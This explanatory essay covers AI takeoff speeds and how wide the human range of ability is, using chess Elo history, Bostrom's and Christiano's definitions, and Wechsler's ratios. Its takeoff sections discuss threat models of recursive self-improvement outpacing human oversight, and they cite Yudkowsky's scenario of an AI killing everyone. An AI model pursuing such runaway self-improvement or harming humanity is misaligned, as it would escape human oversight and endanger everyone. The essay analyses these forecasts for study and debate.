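# How quickly AI passes human ability: fast-takeoff arguments and the human range

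## What human level, the human range and takeoff mean

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far above it. Forecasters have argued for almost two decades about how long one would last, considering durations from minutes to centuries. In the best-known early debate, in late 2008, economist Robin Hanson and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky traded a long series of blog posts on whether a generally intelligent AI could raise its own abilities very quickly, an event nicknamed "foom". Yudkowsky expected this and Hanson didn't. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later took up Hanson's side of the argument.

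Most of the argument is about machines and economies, but a fair amount is about definitions. "Human level" means very little until someone specifies which human and which task, and "fast" has several conflicting definitions.

### Which human, at which task

Chess shows the problem clearly because one scale covers every player. Players earn Elo ratings from their results against other rated players, and the wider the gap between two ratings, the more often the stronger player wins. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the past and future pace of AI, gives a rough guide to the scale in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020): a beginner is rated about 800, an average player about 1500 and a professional about 2200. The highest human rating the paper lists is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from May 2014.

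Here is when machines reached various points on the way up:

| What the machine did | Machine | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Played like a beginner (about 800) | Bernstein's program | 1957 |
| Matched the average US tournament player (about 1500) | Mac Hack VI | 1968 |
| Beat a grandmaster in a tournament | Deep Thought | 1988 |
| Beat the world champion in a match | Deep Blue | 1997 |
| Passed the highest human rating | Rybka 1.2 | 2006 |

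Any of these years could arguably be called the year chess machines reached human level, and they span half a century. Machines had matched the average tournament player by the end of 1968, but took another 38 years to match the best player. Most adults play badly or not at all, so using the median adult as the standard, rather than the average tournament player, would put the date much closer to 1957.

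The early dates in the table are uncertain. AI Impacts found no transparent source for the ratings of the first programs and took 1957 from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who doesn't appear to give a source for it. Another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1000 by around 1950. The later dates are more certain, but they depend on what counts as passing the best human. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in one match, which doesn't prove that it was the stronger player over many games. The 2006 date is based on ratings. Rybka was rated 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, when the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851.

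Human level needs a reference point, so here it means performance equal to that of a stated reference human (a beginner, the median, an expert, the best) on a stated task. The human range is the span from the weakest ordinary human performance on that task to the best. Crossing time is the calendar time between the first AI at the bottom of the human range and the first AI above its top. For chess, it was about 49 years. AI Impacts (2020) gives over 30 years for the board game Go and only 3 for classifying the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The ImageNet figure runs from an untrained person's performance to a trained person's, so it doesn't cover quite the same kind of span as the chess figure.

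All of this applies to single tasks. An AI can have an uneven ability profile, meaning that it is far above humans on some tasks and below them on others. A chess program with a rating of 2902, for example, can't write a letter. Such an AI has no single level relative to humans. Anyone who wants to date "human-level AI" in general has to decide how many tasks count, and whether an AI that is weak at one of them can still qualify.

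Those decisions can move the date by even more than they do in chess. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between what sound like nearly the same event. Changing only the framing of a question, and not the definition, shifted estimates by another ten to fifteen years. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text, with humans checking it, but the figures come from the survey.) The wording probably explains much of the 69-year gap, since it's hard to believe that the researchers had that many extra years of obstacles in mind.

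### Clock times for takeoff

The most quoted definitions of takeoff speed come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom measures the time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading guide to the book, he calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. A takeoff of three weeks would fall between fast and moderate.

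Other writers draw the lines between takeoff speeds differently. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky used "fast" for a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes a fast takeoff as lasting perhaps days or even hours. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, counted a takeoff over days, weeks or months as fast and one over years or decades as slow, with no middle category. A six-month takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition but fast by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's.

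Definitions of takeoff also differ in which events mark its start and end. Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for both a system that greatly outperforms individual people in nearly every field and a system far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. The second could arrive long after the first. It's also unclear whether "humanity" means people as they were in 2014 or people at the time such a system arrives, who would be harder to surpass because they would have strong AI tools of their own.

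The researcher Tom Davidson measures takeoff from well before human level, starting when AI can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value. He predicted that it would take about three years from there to reach AI that can do all of them, and up to another year to reach significantly superhuman AI. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a review of his model, acknowledges having called this sort of scenario "slow takeoff" in the past. Davidson understandably considers the name a misnomer, since four years from partial automation to superhuman AI is slow only compared with a takeoff that lasts days.

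The same review uses Mount Everest to distinguish speed from smoothness. The mountainside is continuous, since every point on it is about as high as the points a millimetre away, but it is still very dangerous to ski down. AI progress could likewise happen without any sudden jumps and still be over in less time than a parliament takes to pass a bill.

### A test that uses the economy

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration. He distinguishes them by world output, the total value of what the world produces, rather than by human level. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. AI Impacts lists this test alongside Bostrom's elapsed times and says the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

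Even a slow takeoff would involve unusually fast economic growth. At 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple case. Suppose that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then starts when AI produces as much as humans do, because total output goes from 2 units (one human, one AI) to 4 (one human, three AI) over the next year. Four years earlier, AI produced only 1/81 of a unit. Over those four years the total rose from about 1.01 to 2, just short of a doubling. Ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

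If human output stays flat, the economy grows by about 2% in the first of those years, which nobody would notice. It then grows by 7%, 20%, 50% and, in the year of the doubling, 100%. Even in this slow case, AI goes from a ninth of human output to three times human output in three years.

If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would start when AI produced only an eighth as much as humans. AI would have added only about that much to total output over the previous four years, too little for a four-year doubling, so the takeoff would count as fast. In this simple model, the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is AI output that roughly triples each year.

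Nobody has to settle what human level is to use Christiano's test. But the test measures AI's effect on the economy, and an AI can have an ability for years before firms make much use of it. An AI might go from human level to superintelligence in three years while most companies are still running pilot projects, then start doubling world output every year before output has doubled over any four-year interval. That would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test but a slow one by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition.

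| Whose definition | Fast | Slow | A three-year takeoff is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | minutes to days | decades or centuries | moderate |
| Yudkowsky in 2008 | weeks or hours | years or decades | not fast |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | days to months | years or decades | slow |
| Christiano | no four-year doubling of output before the first one-year doubling | a four-year doubling comes first | fast or slow, depending on output |

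Yudkowsky has a more basic objection to the economic measure. In his main scenario, output grows at an unremarkable 5% a year until the AI kills everyone, so the years of explosive growth never appear in the statistics. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* drily suggests that the measure would still work if someone could put a dollar value on whatever the AIs build afterwards.

It makes sense to define takeoff speed by whether society could react in time, since that is what people mostly care about. A fast takeoff is too short for society to respond while it is happening. A gradual takeoff takes years, with widely used AI of intermediate ability at each stage. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. These definitions don't specify how many months is "too short", so an author's use of "fast" still has to be reported with that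 author's own figure.

### Four positions, and why the length matters

People often conflate three claims: that there is a lot of room for ability above humans, that the human range is narrow, and that AI will cross it fast. Chess shows that the first can be true without the third. AI Impacts records a rating of 3558 for the best program by July 2020, which is nearly 700 points above Carlsen's peak, yet machines took about half a century to get from beginner to the top of the human range. A narrow range doesn't guarantee a fast crossing either, since AI could take a long time to cross it if progress were slow enough.

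The main positions are these:

- The human range is a narrow band on a much longer scale, with the village idiot standing close to Einstein, and AI will cross it quickly.
- The human range is wide, and AI crosses it slowly, over years or decades in which everybody can watch.
- On many tasks the best humans are already close to the limit of what the task allows, so even a perfect machine would beat them by little.
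- AI approaches human level gradually, and progress then accelerates once AI does the research.

The last of these depends on research feedback, which means AI improving the methods that produce the next AI. *Superintelligence 6* explains what Bostrom calls "crossover", the point after which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from the people around it. Crossover doesn't have to coincide with human level on any particular task. That's one reason a person can believe in a wide human range, expect years of visible progress across it, and still expect the end of the process to be very quick.

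The length of the interval matters because it determines how long people could study and use roughly human-level AI before something stronger arrives. In several years, researchers could look for dangerous behaviour in systems still weak enough to contain, and use those systems to help make their successors safe, but a few days would be too short for either. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar point about institutions, which won't have time for long deliberation or slow trial and error if they have to deal with new problems at that pace.

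Cotton-Barratt and Ord roughly estimated how much a slow takeoff would benefit safety work. People doing this work early don't know what the finished systems will look like, and knowing could make the same work several times more valuable. A slow takeoff would also let concern spread far beyond specialists, which might lead to hundreds of times as much work as had been done before. Cotton-Barratt and Ord guessed these figures rather than deriving them from data. They also thought a slow takeoff would be more likely to leave several competing AI developers instead of one dominant project, though they weren't sure this would be good overall.

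Some people who expect disaster doubt that a few extra years would help much. If the worst problems appear only in systems strong enough to do serious damage, practice on weaker systems wouldn't prepare anyone for them, however long it lasts. This objection is about what people could learn in those years, so it would stand even if everyone agreed on how many there would be.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that people who can influence how AI develops should push for a slow takeoff, because it would allow far more safety work to get done. But they also concluded that today's technical safety researchers should mostly plan for a fast takeoff, since their work would matter more when so little other safety work would get done.

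## The argument that human level is a misleading benchmark

Much of the case for a fast takeoff starts from a picture of where humans sit on a scale of possible minds. Yudkowsky drew the best-known version, and Bostrom later used it in his book. If the picture is right, AI will pass human level almost without slowing down, so it makes little sense to plan around that level.

### Two scales

Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) contrasts two scales of intelligence. People imagine a line with the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right, because everyone they deal with falls somewhere in between. Yudkowsky defends a line that has a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left and extends far beyond them. On this line, the village idiot and Einstein are so close together that a chimp couldn't tell the difference.

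The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to the second drawing when he saw it at a conference in 2006, saying that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, and he put the disagreement down to a cultural gap, since he had read about planet-sized computers when he was twelve. He admitted that this was reasoning from fiction. His remaining argument is that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and differ by what he calls engine tweaks, while the difference in brain design between the village idiot and a chimp is far larger.

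Yudkowsky (2006) gives a better reason in the draft of a chapter on AI and global risk that was published in 2008. Suppose a piece of mental machinery needs ten genes, each carried independently by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have the complete machinery. Evolution can't build anything complicated out of parts that rarely occur together, so complicated machinery in a sexually reproducing species has to be common to everyone. Some robins have smoother feathers than others, but they all have wings. By the same reasoning, human minds should differ only by minor adjustments to a shared design. Yudkowsky compares the differences that intelligence tests measure to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants".

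The chapter also explains why AI progress might take people by surprise. The encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes its claim that AI could make "an apparently sharp jump in intelligence purely as the result of anthropomorphism". The AI might be improving at a steady rate, but people who think of the village idiot as the bottom of the scale would see years of machines too stupid to be interesting, followed suddenly by a genius.

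Bostrom (2014) prints a similar line in *Superintelligence* and adds that it will almost certainly be harder, and take longer, to build a machine as smart as the village idiot than to turn that machine into one much smarter than any human. He was bolder in a 2015 talk, which Haas (2015) quotes at length in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are*. In the talk, AI takes many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimp and more again to reach the village idiot, and "a few moments later" it is past the physicist Ed Witten. Bostrom says there that "the train doesn't stop at Humanville Station." In the book, however, he writes that nobody knows how hard it would be to improve a human-level AI, and that he can't exclude a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point in 2025.

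### The premises

Neither author sets the argument out in numbered steps, but it needs four:

1. Possible ability extends far above the best humans.
2. Humans fill only a small part of the scale, because their brains are nearly alike.
3. The effort of building an AI tracks distance on that scale.
4. Nothing special halts or slows development at human level.

The conclusion is that AI will spend little time in the human range, and that observers who judge its progress by the differences between humans will see a sudden leap. Asked whether computers will ever be as smart as humans, the novelist Vernor Vinge thought the best answer was probably "Yes, but only briefly". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) open their chapter on the intelligence explosion with this line.

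The first premise is that AI can keep improving after it matches the best human. The second is that the range of human ability is narrow, the third is that crossing a narrow range takes little work, and the fourth is that progress will not stall for long along the way.

Bostrom's formula helps show how much the argument depends on the third premise. In it, a system's intelligence improves at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If both stay constant, the time needed to cross the human range is the width of that range multiplied by recalcitrance and divided by optimization power.

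As an invented example, suppose AI needs 70 years to get from nothing to the village idiot, and the human range is 2% as long as that climb. If effort and difficulty stay the same, AI crosses the range in about 17 months. If each step inside the range is ten times as hard as the average step before it, the crossing takes 14 years. If developers also put in five times as much effort, it takes just under three. So even if the range is very narrow, the crossing could be anything from a surprise to a long, well-documented slog, and we can't tell which to expect from the drawing of the line.

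Bostrom argues that once a system looks promising, people will work harder on it, hire more researchers and buy more computing power, even before the system can do much to improve itself. That expectation is reasonable, but it is about investment and would hold whether the human range was narrow or wide.

### From similar brains to engineering effort

The argument's weakest step is inferring that, because human brains are similar, it takes little engineering effort to move a machine through the human range. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, a post on the AI Impacts blog, Grace (2015) accepts that human brains are very similar but denies that this reveals much about how hard it is to build a smarter machine. The smartest people may have better-made copies of the same brain design rather than a better design.

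Grace's analogy is a yard full of rocket cars that look much the same, though some do a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains almost all the design work of a fast car. Someone who is building a car from scratch and hasn't yet matched the slowest one in the yard might overlook this and conclude that anything able to do two miles an hour will soon do two hundred. In Grace's example, the broken rocket car needs an afternoon of tinkering to become fast, while the inventor's first car needs two centuries. She also points out that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one. AI passed the level of dead humans years ago, and this was no reason to expect it to surpass living humans soon.

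She adds that harmful mutations could produce the same spread of human ability whether intelligence is easy or hard to improve by design, so the spread is poor evidence about AI development.

This means we can't infer from the similarity of human brains that AI will cross the human range quickly. It doesn't make a slow crossing any more likely, because the amount of work needed is still unknown. AI developers may also sometimes be in the mechanic's position rather than the inventor's. If they already have a good design but trained it with too little computing power, buying more chips is a bit like replacing the fuel tank. Whether they are in that position depends on the state of AI research, and comparing human brains can't settle it.

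There is also a problem with the word "distance", which can mean at least three things:

- **Difference in brain design.** Humans are then close together, as Yudkowsky argues, but somebody still has to show that a small difference in design takes little work to engineer.
- **Engineering effort.** Effort then tracks distance by definition. But the claim that humans are close together becomes a claim about effort, and the similarity of their brains is no longer enough to support it.
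- **What a mind can achieve.** Humans have walked on the Moon and chimps haven't, so the gap between the species is huge. It doesn't follow that the gap in design is huge too.

In his opening chapter, Bostrom himself attributes humanity's great leap in cognitive ability, since the last common ancestor with the great apes, to "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization". If minor changes can separate humans from other apes by that much, minor differences between two human brains might also matter a great deal. A commenter at Overcoming Bias made a related objection to judging similarity by a list of shared brain parts. Mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by that list alone the difference between a mouse and Einstein is tiny.

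Surprisingly, this is a reason to doubt a slow takeoff. If small changes in design can cause large leaps in ability, AI might make such a leap even if the human range were wide.

Some arguments for a fast takeoff don't depend on the human range being narrow. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) explains takeoff speeds with an imaginary scale on which rats score 10, chimps 30, the village idiot 60, average humans 100 and Einstein 200. It stresses that the numbers are only an example. But on this scale the human range is 140 points wide, more than double everything below it, and the FAQ still describes a possible fast takeoff. The speed comes from progress accelerating around human level. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky says the key issue is the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.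 This research feedback doesn't depend on the width of the human range.

### Reasons to expect no ceiling at human level

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long supported Yudkowsky's work, gives its current case in *The Problem* (2025). *The Problem* concludes that AI is unlikely to get stuck for long at roughly the level of the best human scientists and engineers. This is a weaker claim than Bostrom's claim of a few moments, because it concerns only how long AI stays near the top of the human range. An AI could take thirty years to get there from the bottom and still not pause.

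MIRI cites hardware speed as one reason to think there is room above humans. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and current systems already write prose and code orders of magnitude faster than people do. An AI that reasoned exactly as well as the best living physicist, but a thousand times faster, would get through the thinking of a forty-year career in about two weeks. However, the ten-million figure compares components rather than speeds of thought, and a machine may need far more switching operations than a brain needs firings to have the same thought. MIRI acknowledges that computers also use far more energy for the work.

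Memory supports the same premise. A computer's working memory and storage can be vastly larger than a brain's, and there is no obvious reason an AI would lose this advantage when it learned to do science.

On copying, MIRI only remarks in passing that computers do automated tasks at far greater scale. Bostrom explains in more detail that once the software exists, doubling the money spent on computers roughly doubles the number of copies that can run. If the first human-level system ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands more, but if it needed a supercomputer, every extra copy would be expensive. Copying supports both the claim that there is room above human level and the claim that AI won't halt there, because a group of copies could outperform any individual without anyone having to invent a better design. But copying mostly adds quantity, and a thousand copies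 of a mediocre mathematician might still fail to prove a given theorem. Bostrom distinguishes between doing more thinking, doing it faster and doing it better, and he considers it less clear that extra computing power would make the thinking better.

MIRI's remaining reasons concern the limits of biology. Humans are a young species, and evolution didn't shape their brains for science. Yudkowsky's essay gives multiplication as an example, since most people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. It also includes a more fanciful calculation: if an important insight takes five minutes, a mind that had one after another for sixteen hours a day would have 5,760 a month. No human comes close, although much of the shortfall is presumably time spent gathering the knowledge that insights require.

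Another limit on human intelligence was the width of the birth canal. As an article in Inference explains, bigger brains required a wider birth canal, and the human pelvis became as wide as walking on two legs permitted. Further growth in adult brains would have forced mothers to give birth earlier, to babies with less developed brains. AI developers don't face this limit, and MIRI observes that giving an AI ten times the computing power is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many GPUs, the chips that run most AI.

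This supports the first premise, because it suggests that human brains stopped growing for reasons unrelated to any limit on intelligence. It also supports the fourth, because engineers don't face the particular obstacle that held evolution back at human level. But they may face other obstacles, and ten times the computing power may not produce anything close to ten times the ability.

MIRI also notes that developers can redesign and update a digital system quickly, even after releasing it. This is relevant to the fourth premise because it makes a long halt less likely. It is also relevant to research feedback once the AI can do some of the redesigning.

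None of these reasons supports the premise that humans are close together or the premise that effort tracks distance. Someone could accept them all and still think AI will need decades to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

Bostrom bases his case for a fast takeoff partly on what he calls overhangs, existing resources that an AI could exploit as soon as it was able to. He imagines a system that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at machine speed. It masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks and ends up knowing more than any human. Bostrom's condition is that, before reaching human level, the AI had not had access to this material or been able to digest it. A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* replied that the content and hardware overhangs were one-off events and had probably been used up already. The reply now looks right about content, because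 developers train language models on a large part of the internet from the start, so the models do most of their reading before they reach human level.

### What survives if a premise fails

The argument doesn't stand or fall as a whole:

| If this premise is false | What remains |
|---|---|
| Ability extends far above humans | AI may still cross the human range quickly, but it ends up near the top, and human level is a good benchmark after all |
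| Humans fill a small part of the scale | AI still goes far beyond humans, but people may watch it cross the human range for years |
| Effort tracks distance | Human brains are still much alike, but this gives no estimate of the crossing time |
| Nothing halts AI at human level | There is still room above humans, but AI may spend a long time near human level before using it |

The claim that human level is a misleading place to stop planning requires only that AI can exceed human ability and that progress doesn't halt at human level. It is also the best supported part of the argument. A government that prepares only for AI workers about as good as its own civil servants is making a mistake, even if AI takes thirty years to cross the human range.

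The claim about speed depends on the other two premises, or on a substitute such as research feedback. The prediction that people will be surprised also assumes that they pay no attention to differences in AI ability below the level of the village idiot. That was a fair description of most people in 2008, but it fits less well now that developers publish test scores for every new model and investors study them.

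### The objection that there is no single scale

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a post on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence isn't a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, but nobody has a scientific way to do this. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but its other abilities are much less impressive. Calculators and search engines already outdo people at narrow tasks.

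Kelly is right that the line is a drawing and not a measurement, but this weakens some premises more than others. An AI that beats the best human at every task on a long list is above humans on that list, however anyone weighs the tasks. "Greater than human" can therefore have a meaning without a common unit, and Shanahan (2012) deliberately uses a definition of such AI that relies less on what he calls a notional scale. The premise that there is room above humans can still hold. The premises about a narrow range and about effort are weakened more, because they compare distances. Without a unit, nobody can say that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot is smaller than the gap between the village idiot and a chimp.

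Kelly also doubts that intelligence can go far beyond the human level. He argues that temperature, space and time all have limits, so intelligence should too, and he asks what evidence there is that the limit isn't us. But a finite limit could still be far above us. His own examples are evidence that humans aren't at the limit, since calculators are much better than people at arithmetic. His stronger point is about trade-offs, because a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. This may well be true of the best possible machines, but a superintelligence only has to beat humans, who face trade-offs too. The human brain, for example, had to be small enough to fit through the pelvis at birth.

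People who reply to Kelly usually agree that AI abilities are uneven, and argue that this makes human level a misleading benchmark. MIRI expects weak AIs to have a "strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills" and strong ones to fall well outside the human range. An AI with uneven abilities never has the same mix of abilities as a person. When its weakest skill reaches human level, most of the rest will be well above it, so the first AI that is at least as good as a human at everything will be superhuman overall. This version of the argument is better than the original because it doesn't need a single scale of ability and would work even if the human range were wide.

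But this reply removes the single moment of crossing that the original argument was about, since it says abilities reach human level at different times. Decades may pass between the first skill to cross and the last, and during that time everyone could see machines beating people at one thing after another. Bostrom's train would have to pass many stations, and it's hard to see how the passengers could miss all of them.

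A sudden leap could still occur within a particular job. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a person an hour, and an AI can do nine of them a hundred times faster but can't do the tenth at all. A person has to spend an hour on that step, so the whole job takes about 65 minutes, roughly nine times faster than before. Now suppose the AI slowly learns the tenth step. When it can do half of that step a hundred times faster than a person, the whole job goes about 17 times faster than it originally did. When it can do 90%, the job goes about 50 times faster, and when it can do all of it, 100 times faster. The AI improves steadily at a single skill, yet most of the gain arrives near the end. Anyone watching only the finished work would see something very like the sharp jump that Yudkowsky predicted, though not because the range of human ability is narrow.

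## How wide the human range is

You need a unit of measurement to call the human range narrow. In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), the psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed some of the most widely used intelligence tests, looked for one and concluded that the least and most able people are much closer in ability than most of us think.

### Wechsler's ratios

Wechsler searched the literature for measurements of large groups, from about 200 people to nearly 100,000. For each trait, he compared the 2nd person in every thousand with the 999th, leaving out the two at the very ends because extreme measurements are often errors. He then divided the higher figure by the lower. William Stephenson, in a review with the same title as the book, lists some of the roughly ninety ratios that came out:

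| Trait | Ratio of high to low |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Calcium in the blood | 1.26 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| Intelligence quotient (IQ) | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| A hard learning test | 3.81 |

If the most able person in a crowd has only two or three times the ability of the least able, Yudkowsky was right to draw the village idiot next to Einstein. Wechsler also thought that geniuses had only slightly more capacity than other very able people, and that this small difference produced the vast difference in their work.

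However, a ratio only means something if the scale has a true zero. Someone who weighs 100 kg is twice as heavy as someone who weighs 50 kg. But the ratio between body temperatures of 38°C and 36.5°C is 1.04 in Celsius, 1.03 in Fahrenheit and 1.005 in kelvins, the only one of the three scales that starts from a true zero.

IQ has the same problem. Modern tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so the 2nd and 999th people in a thousand score about 57 and 143, a ratio of 2.5. If the designers had set the average at 1,000 instead, the ratio would be 1.09. In Wechsler's day an IQ was usually a mental age divided by an actual age, which arguably has a more meaningful zero. But it's not obvious that a mental age of ten is twice as much of anything as a mental age of five. Wechsler compared mental capacity to the volume of a skull or a pair of lungs. The psychologist Eric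 Turkheimer disagrees with treating intelligence this way in Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*.

Stephenson offered a counterexample from University College London, which gave about 400 applicants a year a two-hour intelligence test. The low and high scores were about 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. He said a longer test with more questions would widen the gap, since the slowest candidates rarely finished a question in the time allowed and the quickest finished hundreds. He accepted Wechsler's ratios for physical traits but expected much larger ratios for mental ones. Even so, he agreed that people overestimate the range, and he thought more of his readers should try to become great mathematicians.

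### Tenfold gaps and scores of zero

Contrary to Wechsler, AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the human range is large compared with the range of ability below it. It doesn't address how much room there is above. It cites the physicist William Shockley's 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. Some people claim a tenfold difference among programmers too, though others dispute it. In one year of the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Almost everyone in these comparisons was already good enough to be in the field, so the gap between the best and an ordinary adult should be larger.

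Human performance on most tasks also goes down to zero, since a person in a coma fails at nearly everything. AI Impacts has the impression that other people fill the whole range between that and the world champion, even on a task as easy as recognizing a cat. The range is wide in sport too. The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile, although their bodies have nearly the same design.

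These examples are weaker than they first appear. A Putnam score of zero shows that the questions were too hard for that student, who might get full marks on a school exam. The gap between scores would shrink in an easier contest and disappear in one so hard that everybody scored zero. AI Impacts acknowledges that it's unclear how common tenfold differences are, and how much of them comes from general mental ability rather than learning, other skills or traits that aren't mental. The coma patient is also a poor guide, because the human range in this debate starts from the weakest ordinary performance.

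Wechsler and Shockley could both be right, because people may differ little in each ability and still differ greatly in how many papers they publish. Suppose that publishing a paper takes six separate abilities, such as choosing a good problem, and that a researcher's output is proportional to the product of all six. A researcher who is 1.5 times as good as a colleague at each would publish about 11 times as much, since 1.5 to the sixth power is 11.4.

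### The same chess players on different scales

The width of the human range in chess can look very different depending on the scale, since a formula converts Elo ratings into expected scores. If your rating is d points above your opponent's, your expected score per game is 1/(1+10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. AI Impacts puts the human range at about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for a world champion. With that 2,000-point gap, the beginner should score about one point in 100,000 games against the champion.

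The table below adds an average tournament player, the best program of July 2020 (rated 3558) and a program that picks its moves at random. Random play has no reliable rating, because anyone good enough to have a rating beats it nearly every time, so the table's 0 is an assumption.

| Player | Elo | Score against a beginner | Score against an average player | Score against the best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
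| Random moves | 0 (assumed) | 1% | 0.02% | almost nothing |
| Beginner | 800 | 50% | 1.7% | 0.00001% |
| Average tournament player | 1500 | 98% | 50% | 0.0007% |
| World champion | 2800 | 99.999% | 99.9% | 1.3% |
| Best program of 2020 | 3558 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 50% |
| **Beginner to champion, as a share of the whole column** | **56%** | **50%** | **98%** | **2.5%** |

The players are the same in every column, but the human range takes up between 2.5% and 98% of the space between random play and the best program, depending on the measure. When players are scored by their results against an average player, humans fill nearly the whole scale, and the program scores almost the same as the champion. Against the program, the beginner and the champion both score near zero, which roughly matches Yudkowsky's picture. Today's best programs are stronger than the 2020 one and would bring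 the human scores in the last column even closer together.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. No beginner has played a world champion 100,000 times, so the formula has to be applied far beyond the range of real games, and programs' ratings come mostly from games against other programs. Lowering the rating of random play to −1000 would cut the human share of the Elo column to 44% but would barely change the other columns.

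None of these columns is the correct one for forecasting AI, because ratings and scores don't measure how much work it takes to get from one row to the next. The time AI took to cross the human range in chess and other tasks is more direct evidence of how much work is needed.

### Why similar brains can perform so differently

The best argument for a narrow range is that genetics requires all humans to share the same complicated mental machinery. This argument doesn't depend on test scores. Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) explains how such machinery evolves. Suppose gene B is useful only to people who also have gene A. While A is rare, B hardly ever helps anyone, so natural selection favors it only weakly. B spreads once nearly everybody has A, then a gene C that depends on B can spread once nearly everybody has B, and so on. By the time the machinery has dozens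 of parts, the whole species has it.

One commenter replied that B can spread when only a fifth of the population has A, as long as it doesn't harm those who lack A. Another noted that selection can maintain several variants indefinitely if each does best when rare. These objections allow for more variety than Yudkowsky describes, but they don't show that Einstein had a whole piece of mental machinery that other people lack.

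Yudkowsky mentions a more important exception himself. A single mutation can knock out a complicated piece of machinery, so two people can share a design even though it works much better in one of them. Grace and AI Impacts base their reply on this kind of damage. It goes like this:

1. Copying errors give every child some mutations that neither parent had.
2. Many genes affect the brain, and a random change to one of them is far more likely to do harm than good.
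3. Natural selection removes harmful mutations, but only slowly when each one does little damage, and new ones arrive in every generation.
4. The number in circulation therefore settles at the point where selection removes them as fast as they arrive.
5. Some people carry more of them than others, or worse ones, so people differ in mental ability.

A hypothetical example shows how much harmful mutations could make people differ in intelligence. Suppose each child has one new harmful mutation on average, and each mutation reduces the number of children a person has by 1%. The average person will end up carrying about 100 of them, because at that point selection removes one per person each generation, as many as arise. If the mutations are spread among people at random, the standard deviation of the number carried is the square root of 100, or 10. If each mutation also lowers IQ by 1.5 points,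 these mutations alone produce a standard deviation of 15 points, the same as on a real IQ test.

The calculation uses the mutation rate, the strength of selection and the harm done by each mutation. It doesn't include how hard it would be to design a better brain. AI Impacts uses the analogy of a machine. Breaking a random piece often makes the machine work worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random piece would improve it.

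This undermines an argument on each side. As Grace's rocket cars already suggested, similar brains don't show that the range is easy to cross. People who expect a slow crossing also can't infer from the gap between Einstein and everyone else that the range is hard to cross, because mutations would produce a gap either way.

Grace allows that the spread would be evidence about AI in one case, where the harm done by a typical mutation is closely related to how hard the next improvement is to design. It also isn't certain that harmful mutations cause most of the variation, and upbringing and schooling clearly matter too. But Grace's argument only requires a reasonable chance that mutations could produce a wide spread by themselves. Given that chance, seeing a wide spread shouldn't change anyone's forecast by much.

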